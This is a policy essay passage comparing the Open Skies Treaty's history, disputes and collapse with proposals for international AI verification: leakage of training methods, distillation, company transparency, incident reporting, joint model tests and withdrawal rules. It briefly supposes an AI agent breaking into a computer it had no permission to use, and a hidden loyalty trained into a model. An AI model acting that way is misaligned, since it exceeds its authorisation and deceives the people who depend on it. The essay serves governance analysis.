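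The first figure is below 100 per cent because some progress comes from large, improved datasets, many of which would stay inside. The second is still high because researchers would carry methods out in their heads, which the group expects to be the main route. The third is much lower because nobody could leave. It is presumably above zero because no boundary is perfect and finished models have to go to customers' data centres, where a thief could learn something about how the developers made them.

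The effect of these percentages depends on how fast algorithms improve. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This is roughly a threefold gain each year, or 27-fold over three years. If 67 per cent of that gain leaks, and the percentage applies to the exponent, a secret project gains a factor of 27^0.67, or about 9.

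| Version | Share that leaks | Secret project's gain over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | about 9 times |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | about 5 times |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | about 1.6 times |

With a ninefold gain, a training run that once needed a 670 MW site for 90 days would need one of about 75 MW, which is much easier to overlook. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because Plan A would slow the search for better algorithms so that there was less to leak.

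The group also thinks that a secret project would have too few chips to catch up. In its scenario, such a project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips in 2029, while legal AI research has around 100 million, a 200-to-1 gap that good methods would not close. But half a million chips could still complete a run of 10^27 operations in about two months, at the chip speed assumed earlier. The secret project looks harmless if the danger depends on its catching up with the legal ones, but not if a model of a certain strength is dangerous no matter what anybody else has.

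The leak estimates also depend on where progress comes from. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most algorithmic progress may come from better data. Suppose that under total transparency 90 per cent of new methods would leak, but only 20 per cent of data improvements. If data accounts for 30 per cent of progress, 69 per cent of all progress leaks, close to the group's figure. If data accounts for 60 per cent, only 48 per cent leaks. But a new way of cleaning data is itself a method that somebody could describe in a few pages, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count it as an algorithmic insight.

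The AI Futures Project recommends the version that leaks the most information because its members worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. If only the companies and a few officials can see the evidence, the officials have to rely on experts who work for the companies they are regulating. With a public record, academics and competitors could point out mistakes. A cheat would have to fool everyone who might examine the logs, which is much harder than fooling a few overworked auditors. The record would also make it difficult for a company or government to train a hidden loyalty into a model that other people depend on.

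The group admits that total transparency has drawbacks. A company might avoid safety research that could embarrass it if it couldn't hide the results, and the leading companies and much of the American government would probably oppose the idea. If the agreement failed, dozens of companies, rather than one or two, might by then be able to build a very dangerous system using the same published methods.

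### Seeing a method and having it

A researcher who reads a good description of an AI training method may be able to use the method the next day, whereas a photograph of an airfield only records what is there.

A safeguard in the AI Futures Project's own plan illustrates the difference. It would limit the data leaving a research site to about one megabyte a second, to stop anyone from smuggling out model weights. At that rate, a two-terabyte model would take 23 days to send, even if nobody else were using the connection. But the limit would not protect a 50-page description of how the developers trained the model, which might take up 150 kilobytes and could be sent in less than a sixth of a second.

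Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that valuable insights are often no harder to steal than trivial ones. Experts at their workshop said even the central idea of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The researchers also argue that a stolen insight can be worth more than a stolen model in some respects, because the thief can use it in every later model.

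This is a serious objection to copying Open Skies, but it applies more to some readers than others. A method is of little use to a country without the computing, data and engineers to use it. Chinese laboratories have excellent engineers but are short of advanced chips, so they would gain a great deal from a method that saves computing. Halving the computing needed for a given model would help them about as much as doubling their chips, which would be an obvious concern for American officials who have spent years keeping advanced chips out of China.

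American laboratories would probably gain less from Chinese methods, because Chinese companies already publish many of their models. As in 1955, one side would gain more than the other from equal access, but this time the United States would have more to lose.

Some insights also lose their value quickly, because others find them or find something better. If rivals usually rediscover a method within six months, a government could open its records after a year and give away very little. Readers could then check whether its earlier declarations had been honest, but they would get no warning of anything it had developed in the past year.

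### Using a model can be a way of copying it

Rivals already treat much weaker forms of access as copying. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of using distillation to extract abilities from American models on an industrial scale. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, without ever seeing the strong model's weights or code.

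According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies said Moonshot AI had collected millions of exchanges from two American model families, and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens. Companies allegedly used false accounts and resellers that hid where the requests came from. Some asked models to describe the reasoning behind an answer, which the American developers had meant to keep hidden. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the accusations as an attack on China's development, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment.

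The copies seem to be imperfect. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported in April on a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, who said distilled models don't reproduce the full capabilities of the originals. But they are cheaper, and the advisory describes distillation as the core of how these companies build their models. Fair or not, a government that believes this will be very reluctant to offer a rival more access than a paying customer gets.

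One of the agencies' recommendations, that companies secretly and subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, would cause particular trouble for an observation agreement. A Chinese inspector testing an American model could then never be sure that the answers were genuine. An AI agreement would need something like NATO's rule that the cameras on Russian aircraft work at full permitted strength, and inspectors would need a way to check that the model they tested was the one the company used.

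### The companies in the middle

Most of what Open Skies aircraft photographed for military purposes belonged to governments, which could decide whether to show it. Private companies own most of the code and methods in a frontier AI project, and those methods are often their main advantage over competitors.

A METR staff member, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes how much companies control what outsiders learn today. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Every question needed an obvious connection to that risk, so METR could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact anything they liked before publication. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss the full material. In a separate exercise,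 one METR employee tested a company's safeguards from the inside for three weeks and could not tell even a manager how it was going.

METR's evaluators had less freedom than Open Skies observers, who chose their own route. The developer wanted a reason for each piece of information they requested and kept the right to redact it. The evaluators still learned a good deal, and they might have learned nothing without this arrangement, but they could not look for problems they hadn't already thought of.

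The METR author would like total transparency but thinks it would be very hard to achieve, because the government would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable property. It would also have to give up much of the American lead over China. The AI Futures Project sees an advantage in companies losing that property. If every new method became public immediately, no company would gain much by racing to find one. Companies might, for example, stop developing models that reason in a form people can't read, since competitors would see the work and could copy it.

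Security experts would push companies in the opposite direction. To keep the most capable states from obtaining a company's insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe isolated facilities, government-style vetting, limits on travel, and strict divisions of work that let few people understand a whole project. Those divisions are meant to keep out people with the kind of access an inspector would have if they could check a whole training run. A company could probably admit a few such inspectors under close supervision, but it could not admit the public without exposing its secrets.

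### Incident reports and test results

Governments could share much less than this and still learn something. The entries they might put in a common record vary widely in how much they reveal.

| What the record contains | What a rival learns | What a rival can copy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips at each site | How large a training run could be | Almost nothing |
| Report of an accident | How a system failed | Little, unless it describes a security flaw |
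| Results of agreed tests | What a model can do | Nothing directly, though it learns that the feat is possible |
| Direct use of a model | What the model does with the rival's own questions | Some of its behaviour, through distillation |
| Training method | How the developer made the model | The method |

Incident reports are probably the easiest place to start. If an AI agent in one country broke into a computer it had no permission to use, that country's government could tell the other country when the break-in happened, what the agent did and how people stopped it. That would help the other country prevent a similar accident, and might keep it from mistaking this one for an attack. The British plan for a Manchester Compact already includes rapid reporting of incidents.

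But each country would be reporting on itself, and honesty could make it look bad. Suppose country A has 20 serious incidents in a year and reports 16, while country B has 40 and reports four. The record would make A look four times as dangerous, even though B had twice as many incidents. Open Skies flights carried people from both sides to prevent one-sided reporting. The equivalent for AI would be a joint investigation after each serious incident, with both countries signing the same account of the facts, though investigators still couldn't examine incidents that nobody had reported.

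Test results are a better guide to what is coming, but they need a common standard. Open Skies members found this when a German and a French target, whose bars were spaced differently, produced minimum altitudes 20 per cent apart for the same type of camera test. Hacking ability is harder to measure than camera resolution, so two laboratories will disagree about how good a model is at hacking unless they use the same test in the same way.

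The closest equivalent to a joint crew would be a joint test, in which American and Chinese staff sit in one room, put agreed questions to a model and each take home the same answers. The AI Futures Project thinks that people learn much less from test results than from using a model directly, and a joint test would fall between the two. A joint test need not expose the model to much distillation. If the staff asked 2,000 questions and each answer ran to 1,000 tokens, they would leave with two million tokens. Z.AI allegedly took billions, roughly a thousand times as much or more.

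The two countries could practise on publicly available models, so that neither would risk revealing secrets. As with the trial flights, the results might matter less at first than finding out whose procedures didn't work. The tests would later have to include unreleased models to give any warning.

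## Disputes, retaliation and withdrawal

Members of the Open Skies Treaty could trust the pictures taken by joint crews, but they kept arguing about where the crews could fly. Most of these disputes concerned small areas, and several grew out of territorial quarrels that had little to do with observation. One dispute stopped all flights in 2018. The United States cited these disputes as its main reason for leaving the treaty in 2020.

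### Islands and borders

The dispute over American islands ended after the United States opened Hawaii to observation flights in 2007 and the last of its islands, including Guam, in 2016. According to Spitzer, a Russian crew made the first flight over Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands in 2019. The United States and Russia could settle this dispute because nobody doubted who owned the islands.

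Russia restricted flights along its border with Georgia because of a dispute over who owned the territory on the other side. After a short war in August 2008, Russia recognised two breakaway regions of Georgia, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. The treaty required flights to stay 10 kilometres from the border of any non-member, and in May 2010 Russia applied this rule to reject an American and Romanian flight plan that would have entered the strip next to Abkhazia.

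Russia's reading of the rule is correct if Abkhazia is a state, but only four other members of the United Nations recognise it as one. The other treaty members regard Abkhazia as part of Georgia, which is itself a member, so in their view the rule doesn't apply. The Russian Foreign Ministry published its side of this and other disputes in May 2020, in a set of questions and answers titled *Treaty on Open Skies*. The ministry said that the closed strips made up 0.02 per cent of Russian territory and that some cameras could photograph them from outside. Spitzer agrees that observers lost very little through the closure.

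Georgia took the matter much more seriously. In April 2012 it announced that it would accept no more flights with Russians on board and would make none over Russia. The two countries had cooperated until then. Russia and Britain shared one flight a year over Georgia from 2004 to 2011, and a Georgian and American mission over Russia ended on 31 July 2008, about a week before Russia and Georgia went to war.

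Georgia argued that Russia had broken the treaty first and was using it to deny Georgian sovereignty. However, the treaty obliges every member to accept flights and has no provision for suspending that duty towards one country. Russia had closed a strip, while Georgia had closed its entire territory to Russian crews, so Russia had a fair legal complaint too. In April 2018 Russia lifted its restriction on condition that Georgia let Russian crews in again. Georgia did not, and a year later Russia refused to let a Swedish, German and American mission fly over the strip.

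### Crimea and Kaliningrad

After annexing Crimea in 2014, Russia designated an airfield there for the other treaty members to use. Russia says that if it hadn't, the United States would have accused it of hiding its bases. The United States saw the designation as a way to win recognition of the annexation. Both accounts are probably right. The other governments refused to fly there on those terms, so Open Skies flights no longer covered the naval base at Sevastopol.

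The dispute over Kaliningrad was about how far observers could fly over the region. Flights starting from Kubinka, near Moscow, could cover up to 5,500 kilometres. Russia says that between 2012 and 2014 some crews flew about 1,600 of those kilometres back and forth over Kaliningrad, which blocked the region's small airspace and disrupted its only international airport. In June 2014 Russia limited flights over the region to 500 kilometres. It argued that the treaty lets a host country name extra airfields and set a distance for each, and that the United States had done the same for Alaska, which is also cut off from the rest of its country. Other members replied that they had agreed on 5,500 kilometres from Kubinka and that a host must allow effective observation of its whole territory.

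Kaliningrad covers about 15,100 square kilometres. A crew can photograph at most an area equal to the distance flown multiplied by the width of the strip its cameras cover. The table uses the approximate strip widths of Russia's digital cameras.

| Distance over Kaliningrad | Low flight, 3 km strip | High flight, 12 km strip |
|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 10% of the region | 40% |
| 1,600 km | 32% | All of it |

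Russia claims that one 500-kilometre flight can cover between 77 and 98 per cent of Kaliningrad. That requires photographing a strip 23 to 30 kilometres wide. Spitzer thinks full coverage is possible only in rare conditions, with a panoramic camera at an altitude of 10 kilometres and almost no cloud. He also thinks that in good weather 500 kilometres is enough to photograph most military sites whose location is already known. The 500-kilometre limit therefore did little to stop members checking known bases, but it made searching the region much harder. Searching mattered because Kaliningrad holds Iskander missiles, which are mobile.

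In February 2020 Russia allowed an American, Estonian and Lithuanian crew to fly 505 kilometres over the region and called this a goodwill gesture. Davis suggests in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that Moscow may have timed the flight to influence the debate in Washington about leaving the treaty.

### Retaliation in kind

The United States formally accused Russia of violating the treaty in June 2017. That September it announced that, from 1 January 2018, it would limit the length of Russian flights over Hawaii and stop letting Russian crews stay overnight at some air bases. It said these countermeasures complied with the treaty and were meant to bring Russia back into compliance. Spitzer notes that Russia could still observe all American territory. Russia responded by closing three airfields to American flights.

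Moscow also argued that the American steps were illegal. It calculated that the treaty entitled it to a flight distance of at least 1,160 kilometres over Hawaii, but the United States allowed only 900. It complained that crews had to work for up to 16 hours because they had nowhere to sleep in Alaska.

The countermeasures were mild and proportionate, but they achieved very little. Russia kept its limit over Kaliningrad, apart from the extra five kilometres, and each government had a new grievance. Congress then made the American measures harder to drop. According to Spitzer, the 2019 defence budget blocked money for the new aircraft and cameras the Pentagon needed for Open Skies flights over Russia unless the administration certified that it had imposed penalties on Russia.

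### How one quarrel stopped every flight

Each October, a working group chaired by Germany drew up the next year's flight timetable, which the Open Skies Consultative Commission then adopted by consensus as a single package. In October 2017 Russia asked for a flight over Georgia. Georgia refused to approve any package that included one, and Russia would not withdraw the request. There was therefore no timetable for 2018, and about a hundred observation flights could not go ahead. Crews kept in practice with training flights until October 2018, when Russia dropped its request and the commission approved a timetable for 2019.

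The Congressional Research Service instead attributes the stoppage to the United States, saying it delayed the flights by blocking new Russian cameras. This is unlikely, because Russia presented those cameras for certification in September 2018, when the members had already gone eight months without a flight.

In an earlier deadlock, between January 2011 and July 2012, the commission could take no decisions because Greece wanted every agenda to mention Cyprus's application to join, and Turkey, which had vetoed it in 2002, objected.

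A veto over flights across one's own territory is easy to defend. The damage in 2018 occurred because the members put every flight into one package and had no rule for what would happen if they rejected it. If the old timetable had stayed in force until they agreed on a new one, nearly all the flights could have gone ahead. That rule would have favoured Georgia, which could have kept Russian crews out without disrupting its partners' flights, but even without it Russia got no flight over Georgia in the end.

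### The exercise of September 2019

Russia's refusal to allow a flight over its Tsentr-2019 military exercise was more serious, because large exercises can hide preparations for an attack. Russia had approved the two-part American and Canadian plan, but on 20 September its air traffic controllers refused the second part, saying they could not keep the aircraft safe among so many military flights and air defence units. Russia offered a later date and extra time, but the observers declined.

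The American case is stronger here. Under the treaty, controllers may divert a flight only for reasons beyond the host's control, and Russia had organised the exercise itself. A later date is also a poor substitute when the exercise will soon be over. But even this dispute may have been open to settlement, since in March 2020 the American ambassador to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) said that Russia had promised to be less reluctant about such flights.

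### The United States leaves

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced on 21 May 2020 that the United States would give formal notice of its withdrawal the next day. He said it might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance, and President Trump said there was "a very good chance we'll make a new agreement". No new agreement was made, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 November.

Congress had tried to slow such a decision with a law of December 2019 that required the administration to tell Congress 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal. According to *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020), a legal analysis in the *American Journal of International Law*, the administration regarded this as an intrusion on the president's powers and ignored it. If it had obeyed, it could not have given notice before 19 September, and the six-month notice period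 would have run until March 2021. Joe Biden, who had condemned the withdrawal, would have been president by then and could have cancelled it.

Rejoining a treaty normally requires the approval of two thirds of the Senate, which makes it much harder than staying in. On 27 May 2021 the Biden administration told Russia that it would not rejoin the Open Skies Treaty. It had already told allies that rejoining while Russia was still violating the treaty would send the wrong message.

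### Was leaving justified?

Pompeo's main complaint was that Russia acted as though it could choose when to meet its obligations. The complaint has some merit, since a government that overlooks small breaches will find it harder to object to large ones. But Davis notes that the State Department's public compliance reports from 2005 to 2017 raised serious concerns without formally finding a violation. Russia had closed the border strip in 2010 and limited the Kaliningrad flights in 2014, so for several years the department did not formally treat these restrictions as violations. Germany's foreign minister said that he and his French, Polish and British colleagues had repeatedly told Pompeo that the breaches did not justify leaving.

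The administration also accused Russia of photographing infrastructure in America and Europe to target it with missiles. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Statement on Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* said only that Russia "may use" the treaty for targeting. The legal analysis cites a commentator who found few public details to support the charge and noted that the treaty doesn't forbid such use. The United States had itself insisted that the treaty open all of each member's territory to flights. The photographs could help with targeting, but keeping Russian aircraft away would have protected little infrastructure, because Russia could buy commercial satellite pictures at least as sharp.

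Cost and satellite coverage were stronger arguments for withdrawal. The two American aircraft dated from the 1960s and sometimes broke down mid-mission. Replacing them would cost about $222 million, and American satellites could already provide most of the pictures. These arguments would probably have been decisive if the United States had been the only country in the treaty.

The United States' allies had much more to lose from its withdrawal. Many had no satellites, and the pictures from treaty flights gave them evidence that did not depend on Washington. The Pentagon offered to explore giving them more of its own imagery, which would have filled some of the gap but made them more dependent on the United States. Twelve European governments said they shared the concerns about Russia but regretted the decision to withdraw. A group of retired commanders and defence ministers pointed out that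 Russia would still be able to watch American forces in Europe, while the United States could no longer fly over Russia.

Shared evidence does not always settle disputes, however. Russia says that the flights along the Ukrainian border in 2014 "convincingly proved" that it had not built up forces there. Western governments had the same images and continued to say that it had. Because members kept the images confidential, the public could not judge who was right. The Pentagon complained that Russia used the treaty to support propaganda, and Russia's claim about the 2014 flights may be an example.

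The violations look like a weak reason to leave. The main American interest in staying was its allies' security, and a government that cared less about that would not find the treaty worthwhile.

### Russia's demand for assurances

Russia now worried that Germany, for example, could photograph a Russian base and give the pictures to the United States, which no longer had to let Russian aircraft in. In November 2020 Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, asked the remaining members to confirm in writing that they would not pass data to the United States. He also asked them to promise that Russia could fly over any part of their territory, including American bases.

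In *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, Graef describes how quickly this became an ultimatum. Russia submitted a draft decision to the commission on 11 December, which members were due to discuss in late January. But on 22 December the Russian Foreign Ministry demanded legally binding acceptance by 1 January. Sixteen European governments refused on 30 December but offered to keep talking.

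Moscow had reason to worry, since sharing intelligence is a large part of what allies do. But a signed promise would not have helped much, because copying a photograph leaves no trace in the country it came from, and Russia could not have checked whether anybody had kept the promise. The short deadline over the New Year also suggests that Moscow expected a refusal, though Russian officials said for months afterward that they might stay if the United States rejoined.

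After Biden ruled out rejoining the treaty, Russia gave notice on 18 June 2021 and left on 18 December. Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on the withdrawal of the Russian Federation* (2021) blamed Washington alone. It listed 1,580 flights under the treaty, including 646 by Russia and 449 over Russia. The ministry may have swapped the last two figures, since it had said in 2020 that Russia had hosted more than 500 flights.

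### What is left of the treaty

The treaty still exists. The OSCE's page on the *Open Skies Consultative Commission* lists 32 member states, whose representatives meet in Vienna. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty* reported in 2021 that Belarus would leave with Russia, but the count of 32 means Belarus stayed.

It is much less clear how often the members still fly. Russia estimated that the two withdrawals removed about 80 per cent of the area the treaty covered. NATO members don't fly over one another, so most of the remaining members have very few places to observe. Canada had made more than half its flights over Russia and Belarus. Belarus had relied on Russian aircraft and planned neither to make nor accept flights in 2022. After Russia's full-scale invasion that February, unarmed observers could not enter Ukraine, another obvious destination.

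At the end of 2021, when Graef wrote, the members had not agreed on a timetable for 2022. Russia, which was about to leave the treaty, had refused some members' requests to fly over it. Researchers had suggested using the aircraft to monitor the Arctic or help after natural disasters, and Germany had already used its new Open Skies aircraft to photograph its own floods that summer. In 2026 members can no longer use the treaty to observe the United States or Russia, the two countries it was chiefly about. It mainly preserves a legal framework and a set of technical rules, which would save time if they ever wanted to return.

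### Answering a partial breach

An AI agreement would have partial breaches too. Suppose the United States and China each open 40 data centres to inspection, and China then limits visits to two of its centres to one hour. The United States would be overreacting if it withdrew from the agreement, but doing nothing would encourage China to limit visits to a third centre.

Washington could copy its Open Skies countermeasures and restrict two American sites. If China responded in the same way, and each side kept closing two sites a month, all 40 would be shut in 20 months. Each step would be proportionate, but together they would destroy the agreement. Countermeasures of this kind punish the rival by reducing what both governments can see, which works against the purpose of an agreement meant to prevent surprise.

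More observation would be a better response. For every visit that China obstructed, the United States could make two extra visits to other Chinese sites of its choice. Daley suggests this kind of enhanced inspection, or a suspension of access to the rival's markets, with the two governments agreeing on the consequences before any breach. A trade penalty would leave the inspections in place but hurt companies that had done nothing wrong. Either response should expire on a fixed date unless the government that imposed it renews it, so that a legislature can't turn a temporary penalty into a condition for funding the inspectors.

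*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has the most detailed procedure for disputes. A country accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If this doesn't satisfy the accuser, an executive council can require more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members may take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks on AI projects, chip seizures and military strikes.

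The deadlines are sensible, given how quickly a developer can finish a training run. The penalties fit the draft's purpose of stopping anyone from building an AI that could kill everybody, but they would be far too harsh in an agreement that only provided warning. Under such an agreement, a government that sent its logs late or kept an inspector waiting at the gate should face a much smaller penalty than losing its chips.

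### Disputed territory and the right to block

The dispute over Taiwan's status could disrupt an AI agreement, as the dispute over Abkhazia's status disrupted Open Skies. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and Beijing considers it part of China. If China declared Taiwanese data centres as its own, the United States would have to accept the claim or give up inspecting them under the agreement. Russia offered the same choice over Crimea. If Taiwan declared the data centres itself, China might reject the entire list.

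Spitzer recommends a "status-neutral" approach to Georgia, perhaps with the OSCE helping to arrange a flight. An AI agreement could likewise identify each site by its coordinates and operator, name no country, and state that an inspection implies nothing about sovereignty. The negotiators should settle this at the start, because it would be far harder to add during a crisis.

Proposals differ on who could block an inspection. *An International Agreement* requires consensus in an executive council to inspect a suspected secret site. The council at first consists of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a closely related text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. Its council has 15 members and can approve an inspection by majority vote.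 The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto. Majority approval would work better if governments accepted it, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China letting other countries vote to send foreign inspectors into its most secret laboratories.

Open Skies had a better rule than either draft because a state could use its quota of flights without asking anyone to approve the target. An AI agreement could likewise give each state a quota of visits to suspicious sites that need no approval. The parties would then need to vote only on changes to the rules, and the existing rules could stay in force if a vote failed.

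Keeping the old rules works for a timetable of visits but not for a limit on computing. If the computing needed for the same performance halves every eight months, a reporting threshold frozen for two years would miss models that would have needed up to eight times as much computing at the start. In an emergency, *A Tentative Draft* lets the head of its technical agency change a threshold immediately for up to 30 days, after which the council must approve the change. Alternatively, the threshold could halve every eight months unless both governments agree to leave it unchanged. A deadlock would then make the agreement stricter, which would give a government that disliked this a reason to negotiate. However, a government that wanted stricter rules could get them by refusing to talk.

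### How much doubt is tolerable

No inspection system catches every violation, so somebody has to decide how much doubt to accept. Nancy Gallagher, a historian of nuclear verification whose work Daley summarises, found that this decision is political. Scientists can estimate how likely an instrument is to miss a violation, but that estimate can't settle whether a government should accept the risk.

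Her example is the long argument over banning nuclear tests. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off inside a very large cavity. This could work, but it required the right kind of rock, a great deal of digging and nobody noticing the work. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating ruled out a ban. Supporters stressed how difficult such cheating would be. Both sides used technical arguments, but the science alone could not settle whose standard was right.

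Congress similarly made Russia's "complete compliance" with Open Skies a condition for approving new types of sensor. By that standard, a closed strip covering 0.02 per cent of Russia counted the same as closing Siberia. Russia's defenders could also mislead with percentages, as in the claim about covering 98 per cent of Kaliningrad.

The same argument would be very hard to end in AI. Suppose a set of inspections catches 90 per cent of secret training runs above an agreed size. A senator says that one in ten is too many to miss. A second, independent set that catches 90 per cent of what the first missed would raise the total to 99 per cent. The senator then asks about the remaining one per cent, and a third set raises the total to 99.9. Each set requires as much new access as the first, but the number of extra runs caught falls from 90 in every hundred to nine and then to less than one. The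 inspected country exposes more of its secrets each time and will eventually refuse, which the senator can then cite as evidence of cheating.

Some of these demands would be justified. A new training method might let a rival build something dangerous below the threshold, and critics would then be right that the inspections no longer worked. Daley would have experts from both countries test possible ways of cheating in advance, with agreed assumptions, disclosed funding and independent checks of the results. The two governments could also write down their standard before signing, for example that inspectors should detect nine out of ten runs above 10^26 operations within 30 days. Opponents could still attack that figure, but they would have to explain what had changed since everyone accepted it, which is harder than pointing out that the system isn't perfect.

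### How much notice?

The drafts ask for more notice of withdrawal than Open Skies did, and much more from the country that leaves.

| Agreement | Notice | What happens before a member leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | It must cite extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests |
| Open Skies Treaty | 6 months | The members hold a conference 30 to 60 days after the notice |
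| Outer Space Treaty | 1 year | No comparable duty to disarm |
| *An International Agreement* | 12 months | It must cite extraordinary events, and give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines |
| *A Tentative Draft* | 12 months | The same |

Six months gives a country planning a sprint enough time for two 90-day training runs, which may seem far too generous. But if inspections continue until the last day, the other side will know roughly how many chips the departing country has. The country can't add a very large data centre in that time, because the biggest take up to two years to build. The chip count will still become a less accurate measure of how much training the country can do, because at the rate of improvement assumed above, the same chips could do about 1.7 times as much useful training by the end of the six months.

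A longer notice period gives a government more time to change its mind. If Open Skies had required 12 months' notice, Biden could have cancelled the American withdrawal up to May 2021. But a government that is sure its rival is cheating won't wait a year to respond. It may stop cooperating and remain a member on paper. Russia stopped its own flights in late 2020 and imposed quarantine rules that made foreign missions nearly impossible, about a year before it formally left.

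For AI, the legal notice may matter less than how quickly the other side learns that cooperation has ended. If inspectors visit ten times a year, weeks may pass before anybody is sure that a government has shut them out, whereas a rival receiving hourly readings from power meters would notice a cutoff the same day. Lost readings could be due to a technical fault, so the agreement would need a deadline for repairs, perhaps two or three days. After that, the rival should treat the missing readings as notice of withdrawal, whatever the other government says.

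### What a departing state keeps

When the United States left Open Skies, it kept its copies of the images, which seems to have caused little concern. A state that left an AI agreement after learning a rival's training methods would be a bigger worry, because it couldn't give that knowledge back. A promise to delete the files would be as hard to verify as the promise Russia wanted from European members not to share their images with the United States.

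The two drafts try to solve this by taking away the departing country's hardware. Under *A Tentative Draft*, the country must hand over or disable every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. A country without chips can't do much with a training method, and chips are easier to keep track of than ideas. But a government that has decided to leave, presumably because it wants to build advanced AI, is very unlikely to surrender the machines it needs. Only the threat of force would make it comply, and that threat is not very believable against a country with nuclear weapons.

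This condition would make even less sense in an agreement that only provides warning. A country that leaves withdraws its consent to observation, but it has not necessarily become more dangerous. Few governments would join if leaving meant giving up an entire industry.

A more practical safeguard is to limit how much either side can gain before it leaves. If the two governments exchange records once a month, each releasing its own only when the other's are ready, a government that withdraws is never more than one month's records ahead. They could begin with counts of chips and move on to test results after a year or two of good behaviour. This would remove the temptation to join, collect everything in the first few weeks and leave, though it would not make the exchange equal, because one side's records may be worth more.

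If the United States left an agreement that included Britain, China would expect anything it showed British inspectors to reach Washington. China could ask for a promise not to share it, as Russia did, but would have as little reason to believe that promise as Russia had. China would do better to insist from the start that its records stay in China, where inspectors could examine them and take home only an agreed finding, such as whether a training run was larger than declared. Britain could still pass the finding to the United States, but China would lose much less if it did.
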